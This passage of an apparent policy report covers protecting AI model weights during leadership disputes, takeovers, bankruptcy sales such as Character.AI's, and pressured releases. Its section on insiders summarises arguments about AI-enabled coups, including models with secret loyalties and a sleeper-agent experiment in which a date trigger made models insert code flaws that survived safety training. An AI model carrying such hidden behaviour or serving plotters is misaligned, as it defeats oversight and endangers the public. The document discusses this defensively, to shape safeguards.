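If a similar crisis happened today, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also have licensed them to others, and more cloud companies might hold the weights. A licence to use a model doesn't necessarily include a copy of its weights, and the public terms don't specify whether Microsoft keeps one. For each partner, a developer should record which models the licence covers, whether the partner already has the weights, what would entitle it to another copy, and whether anyone who buys the partner would gain its rights.

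### A procedure for disputed authority

When leaders disagree about who is in charge, the safest default is that the weights stay where they are. Nobody seems to have tested a full procedure for this at an AI company. The one below is based on how the controls work and what could have gone wrong at OpenAI. The company prepares it in calm times:

1. Adopt a written succession order.
2. Set up a freeze on bulk copying that a few named people can trigger.
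3. Choose two authorisers from separate reporting lines to approve any exception.
4. Divide custody of the top-level credentials.
5. Tell cloud providers whose orders count.

The succession order should name at least three people, since OpenAI appointed two interim chief executives in three days. It also has to define what proves a change of leader, such as a resolution signed by a majority of directors and checked by the company's outside lawyers. If two groups claim to be the board, neither may move the weights until they agree in writing or a court decides.

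The freeze blocks new copies outside the protected network. It should also block publication, deletion and changes to access lists, because a losing side might destroy a model or the logs. Public services, routine backups and training runs continue. Any director, the general counsel or the head of security should be able to start the freeze alone, since a false alarm does little harm. Both authorisers should have to agree to lift it, and they review it every three days so that nobody can use it to paralyse the company.

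The two authorisers need separate reporting lines so that no single executive can dismiss both. One might be the head of security, and the other a lawyer who reports to a committee of the board. Each needs a deputy in the same reporting line, and a written promise that the company won't punish them for refusing an order while the freeze is in force.

Top-level credentials, such as the master login for a cloud account, can override every other permission, including the freeze. The company can split them cryptographically among several people and require more than half of the holders to unlock an account, so that two opposing sides can't both get in. With five holders, for example, a threshold of two would let both sides in if the holders divided three to two, so the threshold has to be at least three. Sometimes neither side will reach the threshold, which is a good result in a dispute because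 the weights stay where they are. Routine maintenance should run on lesser credentials so that a deadlock doesn't stop it.

A cloud provider will probably take orders from whoever controls the customer's account unless its contract says otherwise. The contract should name the people whose joint order the provider will accept. Once the provider receives notice of a dispute, it should keep services running but refuse to export weights, delete them or transfer the account until both sides agree or a court rules.

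The cloud provider may also have its own interest in the outcome. In November 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud host, investor and licensee, and was offering jobs to its staff. In May 2026 Musk announced that Anthropic would use computing capacity at the largest data centre of his company SpaceX, Gulf News reports. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Confidential computing can limit what a host can read, but the host can still switch the machines off.

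### A dismissed chief executive whom staff still obey

Suppose a board votes three to two one morning to dismiss the chief executive, and nine in ten employees want the decision reversed. That afternoon the dismissed chief executive asks an engineer to copy the company's best unreleased model to a partner's cloud account, so that work can continue there if everyone resigns. The engineer thinks this is sensible and wants to help.

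The freeze began with the vote, so the engineer can't make the copy alone and passes the request to the two authorisers. The lawyers have confirmed the vote and the succession order names someone else, so the former chief executive can't approve a transfer, and the authorisers don't have to decide whether the dismissal was fair. If the partner has a contractual right to the model, it can ask the interim chief executive for a copy, and the authorisers can check the contract.

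The harder problem is that the two authorisers may also side with the former chief executive. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, and they decide independently, there is an 81% chance that both will approve the copy. On the same assumptions, if the five people who share the top-level credentials are all employees, there is a 99% chance that at least three will help. Controls that would stop one dishonest employee therefore do little to restrain a leader whom almost everyone supports.

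The company could split the key to the account that controls the weights into five shares, with two held by employees and one each by an independent director, a law firm and a specialist custodian. Any three holders could unlock the account if at least one was an employee, so neither staff nor outsiders could move the weights on their own. This would slow emergency work and give an attacker three more targets, though one stolen share would be useless by itself.

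This arrangement has limits. The engineers who maintain the controls may know a way around them. If nine in ten employees leave, the board keeps the weights but has hardly anyone to run or guard them. At OpenAI, fewer than 70 people had not signed the letter. A freeze can allow a few days for negotiation, but it can't make staff accept a leader, and it shouldn't, because their freedom to resign is a useful check on a board that has made a bad decision. The interim chief executive should tell everyone that they are free to leave but may not take the models with them.

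### Gaining control through investment, bids and mergers

Outsiders can also gain control lawfully. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of "organizational leverage attacks", in which an adversary makes an innocent-looking investment or grant and later uses it to force access. Their example is Huawei, which the US Department of Justice accused of using legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets. Their description omits hostile bids and mergers, which can cause the same loss of control without any deception.

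A developer short of money is especially exposed. Suppose an investor offers a rescue on the condition that it gets the latest model's weights if a named founder leaves. The clause seems harmless while the founder is happy, but a boardroom fight could trigger it. The head of security should read any term that gives an investor access to weights, research or buildings, and ask whose money is behind the investment. RAND's benchmark for weights doesn't include investor vetting until level 4, which is late for a company that may need a rescue sooner.

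Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investment openly, so it doesn't fit this description of an attack. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft wanted access because it was relying on OpenAI for much of its core development. A partner with a good reason for its rights can still end up with great influence during a crisis.

Musk has also tried to change who controls OpenAI. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025), his legal opponent, alleged that in 2017 and 2018 he demanded that OpenAI either give him control or be absorbed by his car company, Tesla. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that his lawsuit later sought to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to unwind the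 for-profit company. Any of these demands, if met, could have changed who directed the weights, and a firewall could not have prevented that.

A security team should not block a lawful bid, but it can limit what a bidder learns before the deal closes. Bidders can test a model through an interface and don't need the weights. Outside experts can assess the secret research and report only their conclusions. These limits matter most when the bidder is a rival, because many deals fail and a rival can use what it learned. If OpenAI had opened its research to Anthropic during their brief talks, Anthropic would still have known what it saw after the talks ended.

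A friendly merger also changes who can reach the weights. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (November 2026). Musk led both companies, but the merger put xAI's models under a larger company with its own managers and administrators. How the two handled access to those models doesn't seem to be public. The safest course is to keep the networks separate on the first day and carry over the old access list unchanged, then add new people one at a time, each with a written reason.

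### What control structures protect against, and what they entrench

A company can make a takeover much harder by how it distributes votes. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote.

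A hostile bidder could therefore buy every public share and still have less than half the votes, too few to elect most of the board. Shareholders would be just as powerless if the founders ran the company badly. The founders' control ends only once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. The 90 days would give a security team time to prepare. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so an assessor should find out who can amend it and how quickly.

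A non-profit foundation formally controls OpenAI's for-profit company but owns only about a quarter of it. Nadella acknowledged in court that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026, GeekWire reports. Directors without their own staff have to rely on the managers they are supposed to supervise.

| Structure | Protects against | Entrenches | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
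| OpenAI's non-profit board in 2023 | Investors who want to replace the leadership | A few directors who choose their successors | Staff and a partner can leave together |
| OpenAI's foundation since 2025 | A buyer the foundation doesn't want | The foundation's directors | Weak supervision of managers |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | A hostile bid or shareholder revolt | The founders and the trustees | The board dismisses a founder who still has a say over 50.1% of the votes |

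An engineer can't tell from any of these arrangements whether to obey an order to copy a model, so each company still needs the procedure for when authority is disputed.

### When the company's own leaders are the danger

Structures that keep outsiders from taking control also concentrate it in insiders. Sutskever testified that, with few exceptions, whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at handling power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They worry about leaders of AI companies as well as political and military leaders.

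Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power takes help. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse to give it, which limits anyone who wants to rule by force. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful refusal can be inside a company, although they used it to defend a chief executive against the board. One objection is that coups have often needed only a small group of active supporters while everyone else stayed passive. But even a small group can include someone who refuses or warns others.

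The next premise is that AI could replace the people who might refuse. If AI systems ran a country's cyber operations, supply lines and weapons, a leader could do without much of this human support. The AI would have to be very reliable across many kinds of work, and institutions would have to be willing to hand the work over. The handover would probably be gradual and visible, giving governments time to keep people in positions where they can refuse. Governments may not use that time if automation is cheaper and a rival country is moving faster.

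The AI systems would also have to obey the plotters. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and systems with a secret loyalty that other organisations adopt without knowing about it. An experiment described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Anthropic researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a date trigger is far simpler than a loyalty that could guide a model through a coup, and the plotters would also have to deceive their colleagues and outside testers.

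Alternatively, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. Open-weight models are now only about three months behind the best public ones, and several companies compete at the frontier, but Davidson and colleagues expect that a small lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. This route doesn't depend on secret loyalties, so an objection to one route doesn't rule out the other.

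Finally, the plotters would have to overcome courts, armies and rival companies. This seems the least plausible step for an AI company acting alone, since a government can arrest its leaders and cut the power to its data centres. It is more plausible if the government already depends on the company's systems, or if the plotter is a head of state who controls the army.

The full argument depends on capabilities and choices that nobody can predict with much confidence, but some of the precautions are worth taking anyway. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups. Those groups wouldn't need the weights themselves, so the list of people with access to the weights could stay short.

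The company should log senior leaders' use of its strongest unreleased models, and those leaders should not be able to delete the logs. Changing how a model behaves should require two people, as copying it does. The freeze during a leadership dispute should also cover retraining and changes to a model's instructions, because a faction could alter the model everyone uses without moving the weights.

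## Winding up or selling an insolvent AI company

When a developer can't pay its debts, a bankruptcy court has final authority over who gets its model weights. The court's main concern is how much creditors recover, and selling the weights to the highest bidder may be the quickest way to pay them. US bankruptcy law has rules for selling a failed company's secrets and customer records, but none written for an AI model that could do harm if the wrong people obtained it.

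A company that wants to keep operating while it looks for a buyer usually files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Its managers stay in charge but need the court's approval for any major sale. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells whatever is left. Chapter 7 is probably worse for security, because most staff leave at once and the trustee may never have handled an AI model before.

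### What bankruptcy does to the weights

A bankruptcy filing creates an "estate", the pool of property available to pay creditors. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code puts nearly everything the company owns into it, including property that someone else is holding, so the company's model weights belong to the estate even if they are on a cloud provider's servers. But a company may own only part of its model. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler distinguishes companies that fine-tune a licensed model from those that only send requests to one.

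| How the company got its model | What enters the estate | What a buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it from scratch | The weights, subject to any claims over the training data | Court approval |
| Fine-tuned a licensed model | The company's own changes and a limited right to use the original | Court approval and probably the licensor's consent |
| Fine-tuned an open-weight model | The company's own changes | Court approval and compliance with the public licence |
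| Sends requests to another company's model | A service contract, but no weights | Usually a new contract |

Under Section 365, the company then decides whether to keep each contract, drop it or transfer it to a buyer. It can transfer a contract even if the contract forbids this, but a licensor can usually block the transfer of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence. Courts disagree about whether the company can even keep such a licence for itself. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), courts in the Third and Ninth Circuits, which include Delaware and California, say it can't without the licensor's consent. Courts in the First and Fifth Circuits allow it if the company doesn't plan to transfer the licence. A licensor's veto could keep a model from an unsuitable buyer, but the licensor might also use the veto just to demand a higher fee.

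Different rules apply if the bankrupt company granted the licence. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that a customer with a licence to secret weights can probably keep using them if it continues to pay, and that this right generally survives a sale. Bankruptcy therefore doesn't return copies of the weights that the company has already licensed to others.

Section 363 governs the sale. An opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, sets a minimum price and may receive a fee if someone outbids it. After an auction, the court holds a hearing and can approve a sale "free and clear". The company's creditors then can't pursue the buyer, but the buyer gets only what the company owned.

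### Why cutting security can reduce the price

The law protects model weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all. To qualify, a company must have taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The law firm Baker Donelson warns that failing companies may struggle to show this, because they have often cut security staff and spending. A buyer might then pay for weights that it can't stop others from using.

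A head of security can give creditors a financial argument for protecting the model. Suppose a model could sell for $10 million and guarding it costs $50,000 a week. Thirteen weeks of protection would cost $650,000, so the spending is worthwhile if it prevents a price drop of more than 6.5%. Court filings are public by default, so the company should also ask the judge to seal anything that describes the model's design or where copies are stored.

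Creditors may also press the company to sell whatever it can. Spencer Fane, another law firm, warns that overlooking a failed AI company's data could leave substantial value unclaimed. Bradley argues in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* that a company in financial trouble worries less than a healthy one about the legal and reputational costs of exploiting private data. Such a company may also worry less about selling a powerful model to a questionable buyer.

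### Character.AI before the bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, is the most prominent AI company so far to sell itself through bankruptcy. In August 2024 it gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language models, and its founders, the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of the research team, according to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*. The company's top lawyer became interim chief executive. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) puts the value of the Google deal at $2.7 billion.

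Fortune (2024) counted three deals in which a large company had absorbed an AI start-up without buying it, including Microsoft's with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. Such a licence-and-hire deal can transfer both of a developer's main assets, its models through the licence and its know-how through the employees who move. The start-up keeps its name, customers and legal problems, but has fewer people to protect what remains. Because nobody buys the company, the deal may also avoid contract terms and reviews that a takeover would trigger.

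According to Futurism, Character.AI stopped building its own models after the Google deal and relied on open ones. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* reports that the company's operating costs were $18.5 million a month in 2025, mostly for computing, while its revenue that December was $2.8 million. Families also sued the company, saying its chatbots had driven their children to self-harm or suicide. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and planned to close the service if no buyer would keep it running.

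Disney had already agreed to pay up to $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and safety systems. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney wanted the deal to go through bankruptcy because of the company's shrinking cash and legal risks. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney also hired 66 of the 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is nine times the maximum price of the licence, and it goes to the employees instead of the creditors. Much of it is ordinary pay for future work, so it doesn't measure the value of their know-how, but a bidder for the rest of the company would have had to hire an almost entirely new workforce.

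### The auction and its terms on user data

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the rest of the business. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's obligations. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, saying that disclosure could make it harder for the bidder to compete, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*.

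Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 20 November to Character.AI's planned sale, which included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to users registered as under 18. Some users had told the chatbots about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would know, according to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The states said in a filing, quoted in Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, that the contract did not limit what the buyer could do with the data afterwards, including selling it.

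The states also argued that a bankrupt company must follow state law while it manages its property, including its platform as well as its data. In their view, Character.AI can't transfer the platform without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). If the court accepts this argument, states could use similar laws to attach conditions to the sale of a model.

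*Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (Russ, 2026) reports that the judge said he would accept the opening bidder after a filing identified its backer as an affiliate of the investment firm Octave. The bidder stayed after the disclosure and won the auction at a higher price. Its final offer was $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other benefits, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. This weakens the argument that a court has to accept secrecy to get a good price, though one case doesn't prove that other bidders would stay.

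The buyer receives adult users' data so that those users can keep their accounts and characters, but it does not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. If the company relies on the ages users gave at sign-up, the accounts and data of children who claimed to be adults will be transferred too. Leaving chats out of a sale also doesn't remove what a model learned from them. Character.AI lets users in Europe and the UK opt out of having their chats used for AI training, which suggests that it trains on at least some chats.

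The sale is not final. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the states and the official reviewing user privacy asked on 3 December for a seven-day delay. Delay is expensive because the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed. At that rate it would lose $21 million to $24 million by the end of the year, almost as much as the cash offer for the business. Its actual losses are probably lower now that Disney pays most of the staff.

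### Which models were for sale, and who guarded them

Infobae reports that the winning bid covers Character.AI's models. No public account seems to list them or identify who was responsible for protecting their weights during the case. If the company mainly used open models, the bid probably covers fine-tuned versions of those, perhaps along with older models that Google already has a licence to use. A thief would gain little from the underlying open weights, which anyone can download, and the chats may well be the more sensitive asset.

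About 20 employees remained at Character.AI after Disney hired the rest. Under a transition agreement, those who left for Disney are helping Character.AI run the platform safely during the sale, according to PYMNTS. This makes sense because they know the system, but it means one buyer's employees are helping to run a business that another is acquiring. There is no sign that anyone misused this access. A developer with more valuable weights should let such helpers keep the service running but not read the weights, and its own staff should check the logs.

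### What Builder.ai and 23andMe settled

Few court decisions deal with the sale of AI models. The parent company of Builder.ai, which sold AI tools for making apps, filed under Chapter 7 in June 2025. Morgan Lewis and Baker Donelson conclude that the case resolved little because it focused on alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI.

The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe settled more about customer data. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million bid. After states objected, the bidding reopened, and a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder won with $305 million, according to Times News Global's *Judge Approves Sale of 23andMe to Nonprofit After Controversial Bid*. The judge called selling genetic data a "scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers hadn't banned it. Baker Donelson reports two legal findings from the case: state privacy laws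 still apply to a bankruptcy sale, and the court should look at the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date, not at everything the company has ever told its customers.

Character.AI's chatbots apparently promised users that their conversations would stay private. Under the second finding, those promises might not count, although a Delaware judge doesn't have to follow a Missouri court. The company's formal policy was ambiguous. It allowed disclosure during a sale of the company's assets, but a website notice said the company didn't sell personal information for money.

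That ambiguity led the judge to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on how a sale would affect customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Companies often resist this oversight. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius told its bankruptcy court that an ombudsman was unnecessary, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025). Sullivan (2026) reports in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* that Character.AI won a narrower role for its ombudsman than the states wanted.

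The Code has no such official for model weights. But 23andMe proposed an independent customer data representative to assess each winning bidder's cybersecurity and data storage (Bauer, 2025, *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*), and an insolvent AI developer could propose a similar reviewer for its weights. The reviewer would check the buyer's security and ask what it plans to do with the model's safeguards.

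### Stopping a foreign or hostile buyer

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review a foreign takeover of a US business, including one that goes through bankruptcy. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block the deal. A full review can take 90 days, plus 15 for a presidential decision, which is longer than many insolvent companies can wait. A deal that only licenses the weights, without transferring staff or customers, may fall outside the committee's powers because the buyer isn't taking over a business.

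The sale of the US battery maker A123 Systems shows how a review of a foreign purchase can work. A123 filed for bankruptcy in October 2012 after receiving federal grants. That December, the US arm of the Chinese car-parts company Wanxiang won most of the business with a bid of $256.6 million. The US company Navitas Systems bought A123's government business, including its military contracts, for $2.25 million. Some members of Congress opposed the Chinese purchase, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States cleared it in late January 2013, about 15 weeks after the bankruptcy filing.

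An AI developer could similarly sell its ordinary products to one buyer and its most sensitive model to another. The precedent has limits, since Wanxiang still got A123's commercial battery technology. The seller also can't remove a model's ability to find software flaws, for example, as cleanly as A123 separated its military work, so keeping the whole model out of the foreign sale is safer.

Export rules offer only limited protection for model weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal and replace it, which in practice left no licence requirement specific to weights. General export controls still restrict transfers to companies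 on the government's Entity List and for some military or weapons uses, and sanctions bar some buyers altogether. Because the department promised a replacement, lawyers should check the current rules before bidding opens and again before the transfer.

Since April 2025, a separate Justice Department rule has restricted the sale of large amounts of sensitive US personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule could block a sale of chat records even if the weights could legally be sold.

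These foreign-buyer reviews would not stop a US buyer that planned to misuse the model. The main protection against such a buyer is to put conditions in the court's sale order. These could require the buyer to reach a stated security level before receiving the weights, keep specified safeguards, and get approval before reselling the weights. The order also has to name someone who can enforce the conditions, such as a state attorney general or an independent monitor, because the seller may no longer exist by the time a buyer breaks them.

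### The wind-down procedure

Nobody seems to have tested a full procedure for winding down a company that holds valuable weights. The order below puts first the steps that become harder once money and staff have gone:

1. Set aside money for security staff.
2. List the copies held outside the company.
3. Keep essential accounts open.
4. Limit what bidders can inspect.
5. Transfer the weights to an approved buyer or destroy them.
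6. Certify what happened to every copy.

The security budget has to cover pay, monitoring and storage until after the sale. Creditors may have a claim on the money, so the company should ask the judge to approve the budget at the first hearing. Retention bonuses can help keep engineers, but the Code tightly restricts them for directors and officers, a group that may include the head of security.

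The company then adds copies held by outsiders to the inventory it would make for any reorganisation. It asks every cloud provider, licensee, testing partner and escrow agent to state in writing which copies they hold and what right they have to them. Former employees should confirm that they have no copies. Asking may remind some of them of a forgotten backup, though it won't expose anyone who lies.

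Unpaid accounts can cause a company to lose its model weights or let strangers into its systems. If storage lapses, the provider may delete the weights along with the logs that would show whether anyone had copied them. If the company's account with its encryption key service closes, nobody can decrypt the weights. If its web domain expires, a stranger can register it, receive password-reset emails and get into accounts that are still open. Renewing a domain usually costs a few dollars a year, so the company should pay several years in advance.

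In a Chapter 11 case, a supplier generally can't end a contract just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, but it can expect payment for new services. In Chapter 7, a contract normally ends after 60 days unless the trustee adopts it, so a trustee who doesn't know which account holds the encryption keys could lose that account by doing nothing.

Bidders should disclose who owns them before they get access to anything confidential. As in a takeover of a solvent company, they don't need the weights until the sale closes. Bankers, lawyers and claims administrators don't need the weights either, and hackers could steal any copy they held. In 2023 hackers broke into Kroll, which was handling claims in three cryptocurrency bankruptcies, and exposed customers' personal information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kroll Moves to Toss Class Suit Over FTX Bankruptcy Data Breach* (2025).

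At closing, two authorised people send the buyer one encrypted copy and deliver the key separately. Both sides compare a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that the copy arrived intact. If the buyer takes over the seller's cloud account instead, it also inherits any old logins and keys and has to replace them that day.

If no acceptable buyer appears, the company should destroy the weights. It may need the court's permission, because creditors can object to deleting something that would sell. The company's lawyers also have to check whether any lawsuit requires a copy as evidence. If one does, a court-approved custodian should hold the copy offline. A trustee can normally abandon property that isn't worth keeping. But in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about toxic waste, the Supreme Court ruled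 that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A state might argue that the same limit applies to a dangerous model, though it would first need a law that covers such models.

Deleting the decryption keys makes encrypted copies unreadable, provided nobody has kept a spare key. Staff should then delete the files themselves and wipe or destroy any drives that held unencrypted copies. The final certificate lists each copy, what happened to it, who did the work and who checked it. The buyer, cloud providers and partners sign for their own copies. This makes a named person responsible for each known copy, though the certificate can't cover copies that nobody knew about.

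### A developer with eight weeks of cash

Suppose a developer has 70 staff, $8 million in cash and costs of $1 million a week. It has a public product based on an open-weight model, and a stronger unreleased model that it trained itself. It needs to reserve $50,000 a week for six security staff and their tools.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The board reserves $1 million to cover security for 20 weeks after filing. It stops training runs and blocks new copies of the weights |
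| 2 | The company lays off 40 people, then files for Chapter 11. It asks the judge to approve the security budget and seal the list of copies |
| 3–5 | Outside holders report their copies. Bidders name their owners, and any foreign bidder starts its investment review |
| 6–10 | Approved bidders test the models through an interface, and the company holds an auction |
| 11–13 | The court holds a hearing and sets conditions. The company transfers or destroys the weights |
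| 14–22 | Security staff close the remaining accounts and collect certificates |

After the reserve, two weeks of normal spending and $400,000 in severance, the company has $4.6 million left. If it cuts its other costs to $400,000 a week, the money lasts 11.5 weeks after filing. Character.AI expects to take about the same time from filing to closing, so the plan works but has almost no slack.

If the board spends another two weeks hoping for a rescue, the company will have $2.6 million left after setting aside the same reserve and severance. That will last six and a half weeks, five weeks less than the sale needs. If a foreign buyer's review took as long as A123's, the sale would take three and a half weeks longer than the original plan allows and cost about $1.4 million more. The company should ask such a bidder to pay for the wait. If the rest of the money runs out, the security reserve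 will still pay people to guard the weights, as long as the court has protected the reserve from creditors.

The auction produces two offers. A newly formed company with undisclosed owners bids $12 million for everything, and an established developer bids $9 million and accepts the security conditions. Creditors will probably prefer the higher bid. The company should ask the higher bidder to name its owners and accept the same conditions. Character.AI's buyer did not withdraw after its backer became known. If the bidder refuses, the company can ask the judge to approve the lower offer because it is more likely to close without a legal challenge, though creditors may object and win. Alternatively, the company could sell the unreleased model to the established developer and the public product to the higher bidder, once the court knows who owns that bidder.

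### Whether to put the weights in escrow

Under an escrow agreement, the developer deposits a copy of the model's weights with a neutral company, which releases it to customers if the developer fails. Baker Donelson says escrow is becoming more popular as AI suppliers fail. A hospital that relies on a model to sort scans has good reason to want an agreement, since it might otherwise lose the service overnight. Without one, a customer that has only sent requests to the model may have no legal right to the weights.

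Escrow weakens security by creating another copy of the weights, and the developer's failure may trigger the release of many more. Suppose 20 customers each receive a copy, and each copy, including the escrow agent's, has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 10%, compared with 0.5% for a single copy. The real risk could be higher, because most customers have less experience protecting weights than an AI developer does.

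It is safer for the escrow agent to run the model for customers for a limited period than to give them the weights. The company can encrypt the deposit and divide the key between the agent and an independent custodian, so that neither can open it alone. Hosting costs more than storing a file, and customers should pay for it in advance because an insolvent developer can't. Ordinary escrow is reasonable for a model if open-weight models are already as capable. A developer's strongest unreleased model shouldn't be in escrow, because it has no customers to protect.

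## Deciding on a release under pressure

A developer that is running out of money may release a model early to bring in revenue. Each week of testing costs salaries and computing time and delays revenue, so managers looking for savings may cut testing first. They may also loosen access, for example by giving a large customer the model's weights instead of the planned access to a hosted model.

Rivalry adds pressure even at companies with plenty of cash. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the leading developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks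 more acute.

Internal conflict can remove the people who would have objected to a release. It can also leave staff unsure whose approval counts, as may have happened in 2023, when OpenAI's board named two interim chief executives in three days. By mid-August 2026, 12 executives had left OpenAI that year, according to a Business Insider count cited in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

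A shorter test can easily miss a serious fault. If testers have a 5% chance of finding a particular fault each day, they have an 88% chance of finding it in six weeks but only a 40% chance in ten days. Obvious faults tend to show up early, so the faults that a short test misses are mostly subtle.

### What a company can take back

How much testing a release needs depends partly on whether the company could reverse it.

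| Act | What the company can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a hosted service | Switch the model off, go back to an older one, add filters or ban accounts | Harm that users have already done, and answers that rivals have collected for distillation |
| Giving weights to selected partners | End the licence and ask for deletion | Any copy that a partner has kept, lost or passed on |
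| Publishing weights | Stop offering the download | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

A company can withdraw a hosted service, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it closed Sora, its video-generation app. Users had no copy of the model to keep running. Withdrawal gets harder once customers have built a model into their own products, so a hosted release is easiest to reverse in its first weeks.

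Sharing weights with partners is less cautious than it looks, because the risk grows with each recipient, as it does with copies released from escrow. Many partners could do the same work through a hosted service.

### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion

Meta chose a limited release in February 2023, offering the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who asked for them. The weights leaked, and within weeks hobbyists were running the model on laptops and fine-tuning it, according to *The Open Source AI Revolution*. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* describes outsiders who built on LLaMA with home machines and got results nearly as good as those of much larger models. Many of them welcomed the leak, but it meant Meta could no longer control who had the model. Neither account links the leak to upheaval at the company.

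The image generator Stable Diffusion twice became available outside its planned release in 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers first and promised a public release soon. According to the AI Incident Database, someone reportedly leaked the model on the message board 4chan before the release date, and users used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities.

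Later that year Runway, which had helped develop the model, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take it down, according to a notice by Hugging Face employee julien-c in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that there had been no breach. He said that version 1.5 continued earlier work by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, that an open licence covered it, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power for retraining. Stability AI's launch announcement had credited Esser and Rombach with leading the project. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request.

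Even if Stability AI was right in the dispute, it could not have got the model back, because anyone could download it once Runway had published it. One user in the thread shared a demo app adapted to run it. Other users argued that the licence on earlier versions let anyone distribute a modified one. If so, Stability AI had given up its veto before the dispute began. Companies that develop a model together should check what earlier licences allow and agree in writing that nobody uploads the weights without each partner's signature.

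### OpenAI's release rules in 2026

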